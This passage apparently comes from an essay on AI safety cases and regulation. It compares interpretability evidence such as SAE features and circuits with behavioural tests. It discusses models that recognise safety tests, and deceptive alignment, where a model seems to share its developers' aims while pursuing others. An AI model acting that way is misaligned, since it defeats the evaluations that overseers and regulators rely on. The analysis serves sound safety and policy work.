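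The last change could mean that the model is safer or more dangerous than the company thought. The true rate of forbidden actions may be below 1% if the subtraction itself caused some of them, or above 1% if the model could still recognise some of the tests. In both cases the company has lost its evidence, and it would be a mistake to keep the safety case unchanged just because the error might have been on the cautious side. The company could run a better experiment, or limit what the model can do to customer accounts in the meantime.

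A company should agree on these responses before release, because once it has paying customers it has a strong incentive to decide that the downgraded record was never very important. It should also check whether several pieces of evidence depend on the same finding. If the pre-release audit and the monitor for the deployed model both use one SAE feature, a problem with that feature weakens both.

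### Whether behavioural tests serve regulators better

A regulator might reasonably see no need to examine activations, because the harms that the law is meant to prevent come from what a system does, such as rejecting qualified applicants or giving dangerous advice. Behavioural tests measure this directly, work on closed models, and allow comparisons between systems with completely different internals. A failed test is also easy to explain to a court. A regulator who received a circuit would have to judge the ablation, the metric and the prompts, and other competent analysts might well have filed a different circuit.

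This argument seems right for most high-risk systems. If a hiring tool rejects older applicants too often, a regulator can show this by testing the tool on applications that differ only in age. A record of the attention heads responsible could help the provider fix the problem, but the regulator can require a fix without it.

The argument is weaker when a model's behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Barez and colleagues argue that behaviour-based safety measures, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. More tests of the same kind won't help if the model recognises them all. The Sonnet 4.5 audit addressed this worry, which no behavioural score could have settled. But Barez and colleagues are also unsure whether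 current mechanistic methods are good enough for such failures. A regulator should therefore not accept that a reassuring finding about a model's internals makes up for failed tests.

Often the most practical use of a model's internals is to find a better behavioural test. Wang and colleagues used the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small to write sentences that repeat the correct name. Anyone can run those sentences and confirm that the model makes more mistakes on them, whether or not they accept the explanation of the circuit. An auditor with supervised access to a closed model could likewise use its activations to look for weaknesses, then give the regulator prompts that expose them. The regulator could check those prompts through the public service, without seeing the weights.
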